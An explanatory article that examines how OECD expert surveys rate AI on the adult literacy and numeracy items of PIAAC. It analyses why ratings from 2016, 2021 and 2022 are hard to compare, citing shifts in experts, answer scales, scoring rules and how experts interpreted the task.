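# Expert ratings of AI on human tests: keeping repeated surveys comparable

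## What experts are asked, and why answers from different years are hard to compare

Governments and researchers use expert surveys, among other methods, to follow the progress of artificial intelligence (AI). The organisers survey people who work in the field, mostly computer scientists, and repeat the survey some years later. Each run of the survey is called a round. When the answers change between rounds, readers tend to treat the change as a measure of how much AI has progressed.

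In 2016 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, asked 11 computer scientists whether the AI of the time could answer the questions in its test of adult reading and arithmetic. It asked again in 2021, with six of the original experts and five new ones. Other organisers ask experts to predict dates or future test scores.

### Three kinds of question

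The OECD mainly asks experts whether AI can currently solve each item, a single question in a test written for people. Its *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)* describes the 2021 version, in which experts stated how confident they were that AI could carry out each of 113 items. They answered in steps of 25 points from 0% (a firm no) to 100% (a firm yes), with "Maybe" at the midpoint, or chose "Don't know". Each percentage is a rating that reflects both AI's ability and the expert's confidence. A rating of 25% means the expert thinks AI probably cannot do the item, not that AI would get a quarter of such items right.

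The OECD told the experts to consider techniques already covered in the research literature, rather than a particular product, and to imagine a research team with one year and one million US dollars to adapt those techniques to the test. It also told them to imagine one system for all the reading items and another for all the arithmetic.

Other surveys ask in what year AI will match people. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports on a questionnaire sent to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, of whom 170 responded. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a ...". Respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that such a machine exists. The median year for 50% was 2040. The later AI Impacts surveys use the same abbreviation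 for a stricter standard, under which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In a third type of question, experts predict AI's score at a fixed date. In 2021 the OECD also asked its experts to predict, for each test item, what AI would be able to do in 2026. Adding up the answers gives a forecast of AI's score on the whole test. Projections in the 2016 pilot were also for 2026, then ten years away, and the OECD analysed those from three of the computer scientists. The OECD later shortened the horizon to five years because researchers who write grant applications are used to projecting their own results three to five years ahead.

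Anyone with the test items and a suitable system can check a rating immediately, but a forecast can be checked only later and needs a resolution, which is the rule and data used to judge whether it was right. For a test score, the rule is fairly easy to write, though it has to state which system counts and how many attempts it gets. Müller and Bostrom did not name a test that would settle whether HLMI had arrived.

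### Why ask experts at all

When an AI system and the test are both available, the obvious approach is to give the system the test. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* classifies such results as direct measures, and expert opinion as an indirect measure that ultimately rests on direct ones. There are still three reasons to ask experts.

One reason to ask experts to rate AI on a test, rather than give the test to an AI system, is to keep the items secret. A testing body that plans to reuse its items cannot publish them all, and an item that has appeared in a model's training text is a poor test of that model. The OECD's *Reporting the results of the 2023 Survey of Adult Skills* describes many items that the OECD has not released. An expert can read and rate a secure item without anyone passing it to an AI company.

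Another reason to ask experts is that the system may not exist yet. In 2016, nobody had built a machine to take a test of adult reading. The OECD's *Setting the stage* adds that direct measures mainly cover active research areas, and within them tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current systems, so many skills that matter at work have no measure. This reason is much weaker now that general-purpose chatbots attempt almost any written question without special adaptation, and the OECD itself began to explore direct measures after its difficulties with expert judgement. The remaining reason, that no test can show how AI will perform at a future date, is as strong as ever.

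### PIAAC and its scale

The OECD's test is the Survey of Adult Skills, usually called PIAAC (Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies). It tests people aged 16 to 65. The first cycle, from 2011 to 2018, covered about 245,000 adults in 39 countries and economies, and the second, in 2022 and 2023, covered 160,000 adults in 31. The experts in 2016 and 2021 rated 57 literacy items and 56 numeracy items from the first cycle. In a literacy item, the test-taker reads an everyday text, such as a job posting, web page or e-mail, and has to find a piece of information, connect passages or judge the source. Numeracy items present quantities in tables, graphs, maps and pictures.

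PIAAC places people and items on one scale from 0 to 500. A person has a 67% chance of solving an item located at their own score. The OECD calculates that someone who scores 300 in literacy solves items at 250 points 95% of the time and items at 350 points 28% of the time. PIAAC divides the scale into difficulty levels, with the same limits in both cycles. The examples below come from the 2023 literacy test.

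| Difficulty level | Points | Example item and its difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Below Level 1 | under 176 | Find in a bank's text message how long a code is valid (161) |
| Level 1 | 176 to under 226 | Find in a brochure the number of docking bases for hire bicycles (215) |
| Level 2 | 226 to under 276 | Find on a six-page website how to order a recycling cart (270) |
| Level 3 | 276 to under 326 | Decide which advertised advantages of online courses an employee's story bears out (325) |
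| Level 4 | 326 to under 376 | Pick the statement on which a blogger and a study director would agree (362) |
| Level 5 | 376 and over | No literacy tasks of this difficulty in the 2023 test |

The average adult scores at Level 2. According to the OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*, the mean across participating OECD countries was 260 points in literacy and 263 in numeracy. In literacy, 26% of adults were at Level 1 or below, and just under 12% reached Level 4 or 5.

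The 67% figure is a convention. Two older surveys of adult skills used 80%, and the OECD lowered it to match its school test, PISA. After the switch, the same person is described as able to do harder items, but with a lower chance of success on each. The OECD's *Relationship of the Survey of Adult Skills to other international adult skills* explains that this change did not affect anyone's estimated proficiency or the precision of the scale.

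The scale needs more caution when applied to machines, because its order of difficulty is based on how hard people find the items. An adult who can manage a Level 4 item will nearly always manage one at Level 1, but the experts whom the OECD consulted warned that this isn't guaranteed for AI. For example, most adults find it easy to count the packaged bottles pictured in one numeracy item. The experts gave AI their lowest rating on that item because the packaging hid many of the bottles from the image recognition of the time, which made the item close to useless as a measure of machine numeracy.

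### How the experts give their answers

In 2021 the OECD collected its ratings by a version of the Delphi method, a procedure for reaching a group judgement without letting dominant members decide it. The experts first answer a questionnaire alone and anonymously. An organiser then shows them how the group answered, and they rate again, repeating this until they agree. The OECD gave its experts two weeks for the questionnaire, sent each of them a sheet comparing their own ratings with the group average, and held a four-hour online discussion. The experts could then change their answers, but none of the 11 did. Baret, Révai and colleagues, who reviewed the OECD's methods, report that experts often explained in the meetings how they would now change their ratings. The recorded ratings therefore reflect the experts' opinions before the discussion. In the 2016 pilot, the experts instead met in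 one room for two days of discussion.

### What an observed change consists of

Suppose that the published share of items AI can solve moves from one round to the next. The movement has several possible sources:

*observed change = change in AI + wording effect + change of answer scale + change of experts + change in how the same experts read the task + change of scoring rule*

The sum is exact if each term is defined as the change in the result when one more of these things is switched from the old round's conditions to the new round's. The size of a term can depend on the order of the switches. New test items would add another term. Readers of the published figures see only the left-hand side, which is one number for six unknowns. They can isolate the change in AI only if the organisers kept the other five things the same or measured their effects.

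The wording effect is the difference that phrasing makes to experts' answers when the state of AI is held fixed. A 2009 survey of 21 conference participants, summarised by Müller and Bostrom, gives some indication of how large it can be. The group gave AI an even chance of passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, a Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human one) by 2040, and producing research worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2045. These are different achievements, so the gaps are not purely effects of wording. But a headline could describe any of them as "human-level AI", and a survey series that switched between them would shift by up to 15 years even if no expert changed their mind.

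Changing the answer scale affects answers in doubtful cases. An expert who leans slightly towards yes will answer Yes if the only options are Yes and No, but will sometimes choose 50% if the scale includes it.

Results also depend on who answers. Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups, and the median year for an even chance of HLMI was 2040 among participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 2050 among the most-cited authors in AI. The response rate was 65% in the first group and 29% in the second. A repeat with the opposite response rates could move the overall date by years. In a group as small as the OECD's, replacing one expert can reverse the verdict on an item that stands at six votes to five, and each reversed item moves the numeracy result by 1.8 points.

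Returning experts, those who take part in two or more rounds, avoid the problem of changing membership, but they can still change how they interpret the task. The OECD found in 2021 that four of its experts were pessimistic about AI in numeracy and four optimistic, and traced most of the gap to one ambiguity. Some experts imagined a general technique that could handle a wide range of similar questions, while others imagined a narrow tool built for a single item and rated AI higher. An expert who switches from the narrow interpretation to the general one between rounds will give lower ratings in the second, even if the wording is the same and AI has improved. The test items specified the task but not the kind of system that was to perform it. This counts against one advantage the OECD had claimed for concrete items, that experts could rate them without further assumptions about what the task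 requires.

The headline figure depends on the scoring rule as well as on the answers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median year of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI, but the mean of the same answers was 2081. The mean was later because a few people chose very distant years (the form allowed any year up to 5000), which barely affect the median. Both figures exclude the seven respondents who ticked "never". The OECD's headline figure is the share of items that more than half of the experts say AI can solve, counting only experts with a definite opinion. If four experts say Yes, three say No and three say Maybe, the item passes by four to three. It would fail if the rule required a Yes from more than half of all ten experts.

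A made-up example shows how these terms can hide real progress. In the first round, the experts' answers imply that AI can handle 50% of the items. By the second round, AI has actually improved by 20 percentage points, and the organisers have changed the survey to try to improve it.

| What changes between the rounds | Effect in points | Running result |
|---|---|---|
| First round | | 50 |
| AI improves | +20 | 70 |
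| New wording asks whether AI solves the item "reliably" | −8 | 62 |
| The answer scale gains a "Maybe" | −4 | 58 |
| Two optimists leave and two sceptics join | −6 | 52 |
| Returning experts now picture one general system | −7 | 45 |
| The scoring rule treats "Maybe" as No | −3 | 42 |

The published series falls from 50% to 42%. None of the five disturbances is large, and each could result from a sensible decision. If all five worked in the opposite direction, they would raise the result from 50% to 78% even with no progress in AI. This example is invented, but the OECD's numeracy ratings did fall between rounds while AI improved.

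### Keeping the question or improving it

Leaving questions unchanged would help keep answers comparable, but first versions are seldom good. The OECD describes a similar conflict in its tests of people, which need continuity but must also keep up with changes in how adults read and calculate. In those tests, it can address the problem by repeating some items. In PIAAC's second cycle, 28 of the 80 literacy items and 32 of the 80 numeracy items had already appeared in the first, and these common items link the new results to the old scale.

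Most surveys of experts have lacked such a link. Müller and Bostrom worded their questions to allow comparison with earlier polls, and hoped that someone would later repeat their exact questionnaire. In the same paper they conceded that their definition of HLMI should perhaps have specified whether "most" meant most professions or the professions in which most people work. Repeating the questionnaire exactly would preserve this ambiguity, but correcting it would make the new answers hard to compare with the old ones. The OECD wants measures that it can repeat at regular intervals, but it changed its procedure in 2021 and its instructions in 2022, each time to fix a problem found in the previous round.

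The meaning of a question can change over time even if its wording stays the same. Between 2016 and 2021, the techniques that counted as "current" changed, and so did the work that a team could do in a year with a million dollars. In 2022, the OECD gave its clearer instructions to four specialists in mathematical reasoning, who agreed on how general the system should be but still gave diverging ratings. Some counted the progress they expected during the year of preparation, while others rated AI as it stood. Organisers can measure the effect of a revision by giving the old version to a random half of the experts and the new version to the rest. This is called a split sample, and it is one of several techniques for linking an old question to a new one. With 11 experts, only five or six people would answer each version.

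## Literacy ratings in 2016 and 2021: a new answer scale and a trend that held

The OECD changed the answer scale, the scoring rule, the setting and five of the 11 experts between its first two rounds. The share of literacy items that experts rated AI as able to answer still rose, from 55% to 80%. The other six experts answered in both rounds, and the OECD rescored the old answers under the new rule, so readers can separate the effects of at least some of these changes from progress in AI.

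### The 2016 pilot

*Computers and the Future of Skill Demand* (Elliott, 2017) reports on the pilot, which Elliott carried out for the OECD. The 11 computer scientists met for two days at the Russell Sage Foundation. They rated PIAAC items in literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. The OECD left out the last of these domains in 2021. For each item, the experts answered Yes, Maybe or No when asked whether AI could solve it.

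Elliott wanted to know how the demand for skills might change. He argued that the economy at the time reflected computer techniques several decades old, so he asked mainly about techniques that researchers had demonstrated but employers had not yet widely applied. Such techniques need adapting before they can handle a new test, and experts who can assume unlimited adaptation can answer Yes to almost anything. The instructions therefore told experts to assume only published techniques and limited preparation, and the OECD kept both limits in 2021. The budget for preparation in that round was one million dollars. The more optimistic experts thought that ten million or more would pay for a system that mastered the literacy test, while the pessimists thought that money was not the obstacle.

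Elliott calculated AI's score by averaging the experts' ratings on each item and then averaging those means across the items. By this measure, AI performed roughly like adults at Level 2. He combined the result with survey data on work and concluded that 62% of workers in OECD countries used the three skills daily at a proficiency that computers were close to reproducing. Another 13% used them daily with higher proficiency, and the rest did not use them daily. These broad conclusions relied on the answers of only 11 experts, which gave the OECD a good reason to repeat the exercise.

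### What changed in 2021

The literacy items stayed the same, but most other parts of the procedure changed.

| | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | Six of the same people and five new ones |
| Setting | Ratings during a two-day meeting | Ratings alone, online, over two weeks; a four-hour discussion afterwards |
| Answers | Yes, Maybe, No | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or "Don't know" |
| Reasons | Discussed in the meeting | A written explanation requested for every item |
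| Score | Mean of the ratings | Share of items on which most experts say Yes |

The five-point scale let experts distinguish a firm Yes from a leaning towards Yes. The written explanations were meant to show why experts disagreed, and a further question covered which parts of a task AI could do if it could not do the whole. In the pilot, there had been so little time that exchanges about a particular technique went no further than mentioning a relevant research article.

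These improvements alone could also have changed the ratings. Someone who has to write down a reason for a rating may be more careful, or more sceptical, than someone answering in a room full of colleagues. No group answered under the old conditions in 2021, so the OECD could not measure this effect. It later classed both rounds as a "behavioural approach", in which small groups of experts discuss their judgements, but in 2021 the experts recorded their judgements before the discussion.

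### Putting the two rounds on one scale

To compare the rounds, the OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* reduced the five-point scale to the three answers used in 2016. Ratings of 0% and 25% became No, 50% became Maybe, and 75% and 100% became Yes. The OECD also rescored the 2016 answers by majority, so the 2016 results in this comparison differ from those Elliott published.

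Rescoring removes differences caused by the scoring rule, because it applies the same calculation to both sets of answers. The recoding can still leave a difference, because it assumes that a person who chose 75% in 2021 would have said Yes in 2016, when they might well have said Maybe. Suppose one expert is sure that AI can solve an item, two are sure that it cannot, and three lean towards Yes. On the 2021 scale the three choose 75%, the recoding turns their answers into Yes votes, and the item passes by four to two. If the same three had answered Maybe in 2016, the item would have failed by two to one, even though AI's abilities were the same.

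The number of uncertain answers suggests that this did not happen on a large scale. If many experts who leaned toward yes or no had moved from Maybe to 25% or 75%, there should have been fewer uncertain answers in 2021. But about 40% of the literacy items drew three or more answers of Maybe or "Don't know" in 2016, and about 40% in 2021. This evidence is indirect, since real doubt could have grown enough to hide the effect, but it is the best available without people who answered on both scales.

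### One item under each scoring rule

The OECD used more than one rule, and the choice of rule matters. For example, if 11 experts rated a hypothetical item 100, 100, 75, 75, 75, 50, 50, 25, 25, 25 and 0, recoding would give five Yes votes, four No votes and two Maybes.

Five of the nine definite votes are Yes, so the item counts as one that AI can solve under the simple majority rule used for the headline figure. A stricter version requires two-thirds of the definite votes to agree. Five of nine falls short, and the OECD leaves such items out of the calculation instead of counting them as failures.

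The OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* also describes a weighted rule, under which a rating of 75% counts as 0.75 of a Yes and a rating of 25% as 0.75 of a No. The invented item then has 4.25 votes for Yes and 3.25 for No. The OECD does not state what total it divides these by, but its tables suggest the number of experts who gave a definite answer, here nine, rather than the sum of the weights, here 7.5. If it divided by the sum of the weights, the two shares would always add up to 100%, and an item could miss a majority only through an exact tie. In numeracy, 53 of the 56 items had a simple majority before weighting and only 42 after it, which would mean 14 exact ties, a very unlikely result. Dividing by the number of experts explains the drop, because an expert who answers 75% adds 1 to the total but only 0.75 to the Yes votes. On that reading, the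 invented item gets 47% for Yes and 36% for No, so it has no majority and drops out.

Another version of the weighted rule counts each Maybe as half a Yes, which brings the item's Yes side to 5.25. The total cannot include all 11 experts. If it did, the Maybes would pull the share towards 50% and could not create a new majority, yet the number of numeracy items with a majority rose again, from 42 to 48. The tables fit a total that still leaves out the Maybes, and the item then passes with 58%.

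| Rule | Calculation for the invented item | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, Maybe left out | 5 / 9 = 56% Yes | Counts as solved |
| Two-thirds majority, Maybe left out | 5 / 9 = 56% Yes | Drops out |
| Weighted, Maybe left out | 4.25 / 9 = 47% Yes | Drops out |
| Weighted, Maybe as half a Yes | 5.25 / 9 = 58% Yes | Counts as solved |
| Unweighted, Maybe as half a Yes | 6 / 11 = 55% Yes | Counts as solved |
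| Mean of the ratings | 600 / 11 = 55 | Counts as 0.55 of an item |

As a check, the OECD compared the two years using the unweighted rule that counts each Maybe as half a Yes. Scores were higher in both years, and the rise between them was similar. This check is weaker than it looks. As the OECD describes the rule, it divides by all ratings, so the Maybes again pull every share towards 50% but never past it. An item that passed still passes. An item that failed cannot start to pass, but it can lose its majority of No votes and drop out of the total, which is enough to raise the score.

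The mean, which the pilot used, can differ greatly from the majority measure when votes are close. If every item on a test gets four Yes votes and five No votes, AI scores 0% on the majority measure and 44% on the mean. If one expert per item then changes from No to Yes, the majority measure rises to 100% and the mean to 56%. A change from five Yes votes out of nine to all nine does not affect the majority measure. A rise of 25 points on the majority measure therefore does not mean that the experts' opinions moved by 25 points. The OECD preferred the majority because its result is easier to interpret, and accepted that it disregards minority opinions.

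### The literacy results

The table below gives the share of literacy items that a simple majority of experts judged AI able to solve, leaving out Maybe answers. The first pair of results covers all 11 experts in each round, and the second covers the six who took part in both.

| Difficulty level | Items in the test | All experts, 2016 | All experts, 2021 | Returning experts, 2016 | Returning experts, 2021 |
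|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 15 | 71% | 93% | 63% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 48% | 68% | 33% | 76% |
| Level 4 and above | 12 | 20% | 70% | 22% | 78% |
| Whole test | 57 | 55% | 80% | 48% | 85% |

The whole test also includes seven items at Level 1 or below, and the 2021 experts thought AI could solve all of them. The 80% for 2021 is based on 54 items, because items without a majority are excluded. A majority thought AI could solve 43 of the 54.

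Ratings rose by about 20 points at Levels 2 and 3 and by 50 points at Level 4 and above. In 2016 the ratings fell steeply from the easier items to the harder ones, much as people's performance does. In 2021 they fell only as far as Level 3, and the experts rated the hardest items no harder for AI than the Level 3 items. That may reflect how language technology works, but the top group has only 12 items. Two of them had no majority in 2021, so each of the other ten counts for ten points.

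The OECD expects an adult of average proficiency to solve 68% of the items at Level 2, 43% at Level 3 and 20% at Level 4 and above. The rescored ratings for 2016 are within five points of these figures at each level, so the experts in effect rated AI about level with an average adult reader. This agrees with Elliott's original conclusion, which he reached with a different scoring rule. In 2021 the ratings for AI were well above the results expected of an average adult, and the OECD likened AI's performance to that of adults at Level 3, or Level 4 on the hardest items.

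### Agreement and doubt among the experts

A five-to-four majority and a nine-to-nothing majority count the same in these results, so the OECD also calculated the average size of the majorities. On the average literacy item, 75% of the experts who gave a definite answer agreed with the majority in 2016, and 78% did in 2021. Because a majority cannot be smaller than half, even nine people voting by coin toss would produce an average majority of 64%. The experts agreed clearly more than that, though a typical verdict in 2021 still had about seven votes on one side and two on the other.

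In both rounds, the experts agreed most on the easiest items and less as the items got harder. Majorities were larger in 2021 than in 2016 at Levels 2 and 3 but smaller at Level 4 and above, where the ratings had risen most.

The experts were also less certain about harder items. In 2021, a fifth of all literacy answers were "Maybe" or "Don't know", with 8% at Level 1 and below and between 20% and 23% at the higher levels. Only 11 of the 57 items received no uncertain answers. When the OECD left out the items with three or more uncertain answers, the overall 2021 results stayed roughly the same, though scores on the difficult items were somewhat lower.

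In the discussion, some of the disagreement proved to be about the form of the items, not their language. One Level 2 item shows a short newspaper article with two bar charts, each ranking ten countries on a financial indicator. The reader has to name two countries whose values fall within a given range, and can do so without reading the article. The experts agreed that charts were still difficult for AI. Some answered Yes anyway, because a team with enough similar charts could train a system for the task within the year and the budget. Others answered No, because no general question-answering system could yet handle charts, images and text together. The group split evenly on several items of this kind. Experts also thought computers might have considerable trouble with some ways of giving an answer, such as clicking on it, though these have little to do with literacy.

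Experts also disagreed about how much understanding an item demands. Some thought a system could find certain answers by "shallow" processing, such as by choosing the passage whose wording most resembles the question, and they gave higher ratings. Others expected a system to interpret the text's meaning, because it would also have to handle similar tasks outside the test.

As a result, the share of Yes among an expert's definite literacy answers in 2021 ranged from 46% for the most pessimistic expert to 100% for the most optimistic. This 54-point spread is more than twice the 25-point rise from 2016 to 2021.

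### The significance tests

Because the experts' ratings vary so much, a difference between two groups of 11 could arise by chance, so the OECD ran two tests to check. Both use each expert's average rating rather than the majority measure behind the 55% and 80% figures. A t-test divides the difference between the rounds by an estimate of how much that difference would vary by chance. The resulting p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if there had been no real change.

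The OECD reports t(20) = 1.5 and p = 0.08 for the full groups, and calls the increase significant. The 20 is the number of degrees of freedom (22 ratings minus two). The result is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value also appears to be one-sided, so it counts only the chance of a rise this large. A two-sided test, which also counts the chance of an equally large fall, gives about 0.15 for the same t.

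For the six returning experts, the OECD compared each person's 2021 average with their 2016 average and reported t(5) = 2 and p = 0.05. This p-value also fits a one-sided test, since the two-sided value is about 0.10. The chapter is inconsistent, because its matching test for numeracy (t(5) = 0.49, p = 0.65) is two-sided.

A one-sided test is defensible if the researchers decide beforehand that only a rise would count. That is hard to argue here, because the numeracy ratings from the same survey fell and the OECD had to explain why. Two-sided tests are fairer, and neither literacy test is significant at the 0.05 level when it is two-sided.

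The test on the full groups also wrongly treats the 22 averages as coming from 22 different people, although six people supplied two each. If people who rate AI highly in one round also tend to do so in the next, the test overstates the chance variation and is too conservative. The paired test avoids this problem but has only six people to work with. Its t of 2 gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall about 0.3 times the size of the observed rise to a rise about 2.3 times its size, so the six experts' averages alone don't rule out either no change or a rise twice as large as the one observed.

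Counting only whether each expert's rating rose or fell gives a similar result. Five of the six returning experts gave higher literacy ratings in 2021. If each rating were equally likely to rise or fall, at least five of the six would rise 11% of the time. The exception was Vasile Rus, who said he had imagined a more general system the second time. Excluding him would leave five rises out of five, which would happen by chance 3% of the time, but excluding him would be dubious. He had to explain his rating because it moved in the unexpected direction, and the OECD does not report whether any of the other five had also changed their interpretation.

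### Why the rise is credible, and how large it was

The main evidence that the rise is real is that the known disturbances are either too small to explain it or work in the opposite direction. The most obvious alternative explanation is the change of experts. The five who left after 2016 had given middling to high ratings, so their departure should have lowered the group's result. Of the five who replaced them, two had the lowest literacy averages of the 2021 group, two had the highest and one was in between. Among the experts who stayed, the majority measure rose by 37 points, more than in the full groups. That figure is noisier because at most six votes decide each item, but it makes it unlikely that the newcomers caused the increase.

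The scoring rule cannot explain the rise either. When the OECD averaged the ratings, as the pilot had done, literacy ratings were higher in 2021 than in 2016 at every level of difficulty. Averaging is a better check than counting Maybe as half a Yes, because every vote affects the mean, regardless of which side of 50% an item falls on. The only documented change in how an expert understood the task was Rus's, and it lowered the ratings.

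The experts also had good reason to raise their ratings. In 2018 researchers introduced ELMo, GPT and BERT, early examples of large pre-trained language models, which learn from huge amounts of text before anyone adapts them to a particular task. These models beat the previous best results on many of the field's own language tests. The experts knew these tests well and considered some of them, such as the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, very similar to the PIAAC literacy items. They had the test results in mind when they answered, so their ratings and those results are not independent pieces of evidence.

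The combined effect of the new scale, the online setting and the request for written reasons remains untested. Comparing the returning experts' ratings with their own earlier ones cannot isolate this effect, because those experts went through all the same changes. The new procedure would have had to raise literacy ratings by 25 points to account for the whole rise. However, the same experts used the same procedure for numeracy, and the full group's numeracy ratings fell. A general push towards Yes of that size is therefore unlikely, though a smaller one is quite possible.

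The size of the rise is much less certain than its direction. By the majority measure, the rise is 25 points for the full groups and 37 for the returning experts, and neither figure is an estimate of how many more items a machine could have solved. At Level 4 and above, the averages show a smaller increase than the majority measure. The OECD attributes this difference to the small number of items and the greater disagreement about them.

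The OECD's counts of agreement give some idea of how fragile the 2021 result is. Of the 54 literacy items with a simple majority, 48 also had a two-thirds majority, so the verdict on the other six was fairly weak. Different verdicts on those six could change the overall result by up to 11 points between the best case and the worst. That is less than half of the rise since 2016, although the 2016 result will have had weak majorities of its own. The result at Level 4 and above is more fragile. Seven of the ten items with a simple majority passed (70%), compared with six of the seven items with a two-thirds majority (86%). Depending on the verdicts on the other three items, the score across all ten could be anywhere from 60% to 90%.

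## Numeracy ratings in 2016, 2021 and 2022: why rated ability fell while AI improved

In December 2021, the 11 experts rated the 56 numeracy items in the same online survey as the literacy items. They disagreed so much about numeracy that the OECD asked four more specialists to rate those items in September 2022. By majority vote, the 15 experts judged that AI could solve 66% of the numeracy test, 14 percentage points less than in 2016. The OECD reports that the rating fell by 19 points at Level 3, by 35 points at Level 4 and above, and by less on the easier items. It calls the decline implausible.

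A real fall in AI's numeracy between 2016 and 2021 is implausible because the experts were rating published techniques, which stay in the literature. Anything a team could have built in 2016 it could also have built in 2021, so the true level of ability could not have fallen.

How much AI's numeracy improved is less certain. According to the OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*, the experts' discussion suggested that it had probably not changed much between 2016 and 2021. Few researchers had worked on problems that combine everyday knowledge with words or pictures, and companies had invested mainly in specialised areas such as software verification. Progress became much faster in 2021 and 2022, when researchers released large collections of mathematics problems and built models to solve them. AI therefore probably improved only a little before the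 main round, and a good deal between that round and the re-rating.

### Where the fall occurred

The table shows the pooled verdicts of the 15 experts. The numbers of solvable items follow from the shares that the OECD published.

| Difficulty level | Items in the test | Items with a majority | Judged solvable | Share | Change since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 9 | 9 | 6 | 67% | smaller fall |
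| Level 2 | 21 | 20 | 15 | 75% | smaller fall |
| Level 3 | 20 | 19 | 12 | 63% | −19 points |
| Level 4 and above | 6 | 5 | 2 | 40% | −35 points |
| Whole test | 56 | 53 | 35 | 66% | −14 points |

The largest fall, from 75% in 2016 to 40% at Level 4 and above, involves very few items. The group has only six items, so a score of 75% must mean three out of four, and the later score of 40% must mean two out of five. The number of these items that a majority of experts thought AI could not answer rose from one to three.

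In its later volume on assessment methods, the OECD gives the fall at Level 3 as 16 points instead of 19 and does not explain the difference. Each of the 19 items with a majority is worth about five points, so the gap is less than one item.

The OECD calculates that an average adult solves about 57% of the numeracy test and an adult at Level 3 solves 74%. The experts placed AI between the two, but its scores varied with difficulty differently from a person's. An adult at Level 2 gets 89% of the easiest items right and does steadily worse as the items get harder. The experts gave AI only 67% on the easiest items and its highest score on Level 2 items.

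### A numeracy item that depends on image recognition

The item with the packaged bottles helps explain why AI could do badly on easy questions. Test designers can assume that nearly all adults will recognise a partly covered bottle, but AI systems of the time often could not, and this weakness in vision lowered AI's numeracy score.

Experts had pointed out this problem in the pilot. Some suggested that the group first list the capabilities each item requires and then rate AI on each capability. The OECD decided against this because the experts would have had to agree on a set of categories and on which ones each item needed. It relied instead on its new question about which parts of a task AI could do, but only a few experts answered it, and the OECD dropped it from later surveys.

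The bottle item cannot explain a fall in ratings between rounds, since the picture stayed the same and image recognition did not get worse. But experts have to decide for themselves what they are rating in items like this one. One may ignore the picture because the test is about numbers, while another may rate the task exactly as it appears. Experts face more of these choices with numeracy items than with literacy items, because more numeracy items contain graphs, maps, tables and photographs.

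### One tool per item or one system for all

The OECD attributes the fall mainly to how general a system the experts had in mind. Their discussion of one Level 2 item, a salesperson's mileage logbook, illustrates this. The test-taker must estimate the expenses due for the last trip by multiplying the miles travelled by a rate per mile and adding a fixed daily amount. With invented figures, 200 miles at $0.30 per mile plus $40 makes $100.

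The OECD reports that one group of experts gave the logbook item a high rating. They argued that a team could take a general question-answering system and train it further on many similar tables. Others accepted that this might work for the logbook but gave the item a low rating because they were rating a single system that also had to solve the other 55 numeracy items. They doubted that anyone could build solutions for all the items and combine them in one system.

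Experts were supposed to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, which should have ruled out the more lenient interpretation, but the instructions did not specify how unified that system had to be. One optimist proposed a classifier that would identify each question's type and pass the question to a separate tool trained for that type. This counts as one system in that a single machine takes the whole test, but it consists of narrow tools and would break down if the questions changed slightly.

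One expert who gave a mid-range rating preferred a set of more general components for language, images, analogies and problem solving. Some experts who gave low ratings had in mind a single model that learns from text and images together and handles many kinds of task. Such models were still in development in 2021. Each expert was therefore largely rating the design they had chosen.

Other experts imagined a more general system than the instructions described, one that could solve diverse mathematical problems as flexibly as people do, including problems outside the test. The two sides hardly disagreed about the technology. According to the OECD, both seemed to accept that a number of narrow solutions could solve the test and that general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

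If so, the average rating depends heavily on how many experts choose each interpretation. Let *p* be the share who imagine narrow tools, *N* their average rating and *G* the average rating of those who imagine a general system:

*group average = p × N + (1 − p) × G*

The optimists among the 15 experts had averages between 80% and 100%, and the pessimists between 0% and 20%. If we take the midpoints of these ranges, 90 for the narrow interpretation (*N*) and 10 for the general one (*G*), one person in a group of 11 who switches from narrow to general lowers the group average by about seven points. Two would lower it by almost 15 points, even if nobody's opinion of AI changed.

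This calculation simplifies the real group, which also had members in the middle. But it shows that differences in interpretation could explain the fall if more experts imagined a general system in 2021 than in 2016. When the OECD explains the decline, it describes the instruction to imagine one system as a feature of the 2021 survey, but elsewhere it says the instruction was part of its PIAAC studies in general. If the instruction was new in 2021, at least part of the change is a wording effect; otherwise, experts interpreted the same words differently. The evidence that interpretations shifted comes mainly from one person.

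### The six experts who answered twice

Six experts rated the numeracy items in both rounds. For each of them, the OECD gives the share of Yes among their definite answers.

| Expert | Field | 2016 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | Reasoning by analogy | 51% | 98% | +47 |
| Art Graesser | Cognitive science and text comprehension | 21% | 59% | +38 |
| Ernest Davis | Commonsense knowledge | 19% | 48% | +29 |
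| Jim Spohrer | Cognitive systems for services | 91% | 98% | +7 |
| Jerry Hobbs | Computational linguistics | 98% | 95% | −3 |
| Vasile Rus | Natural language processing | 70% | 2% | −68 |
| Mean of all six | | 58% | 67% | +8 |
| Mean without Rus | | 56% | 80% | +24 |

Four of the six experts gave clearly or slightly higher ratings in 2021, and Hobbs's ratings barely changed. Rus's ratings fell by 68 points, and he said he had assumed a more general system the second time, as he had in literacy. His drop cancels about two-thirds of the rise among the other five. The median change, which a single extreme value cannot distort like this, is a rise of 18 points.

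The OECD's paired t-test gives t(5) = 0.49 and p = 0.65, so chance could easily produce the rise of eight points. The six changes vary so widely that the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 36 points to a rise of about 52. The data come close to showing a rise only without Rus, the expert whose ratings contradict it. The interval then runs from a fall of about three points to a rise of about 50, with a p-value of about 0.07.

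Leaving him out is as dubious here as it was in literacy. If AI's numeracy hardly changed in those five years, as the experts' discussion suggested, Forbus's rise of 47 points is as odd as Rus's fall of 68. Forbus may have learned of new techniques, but he may also have moved to a narrower interpretation. Nobody recorded what each expert had in mind in 2016, so the averages cannot show why the ratings changed.

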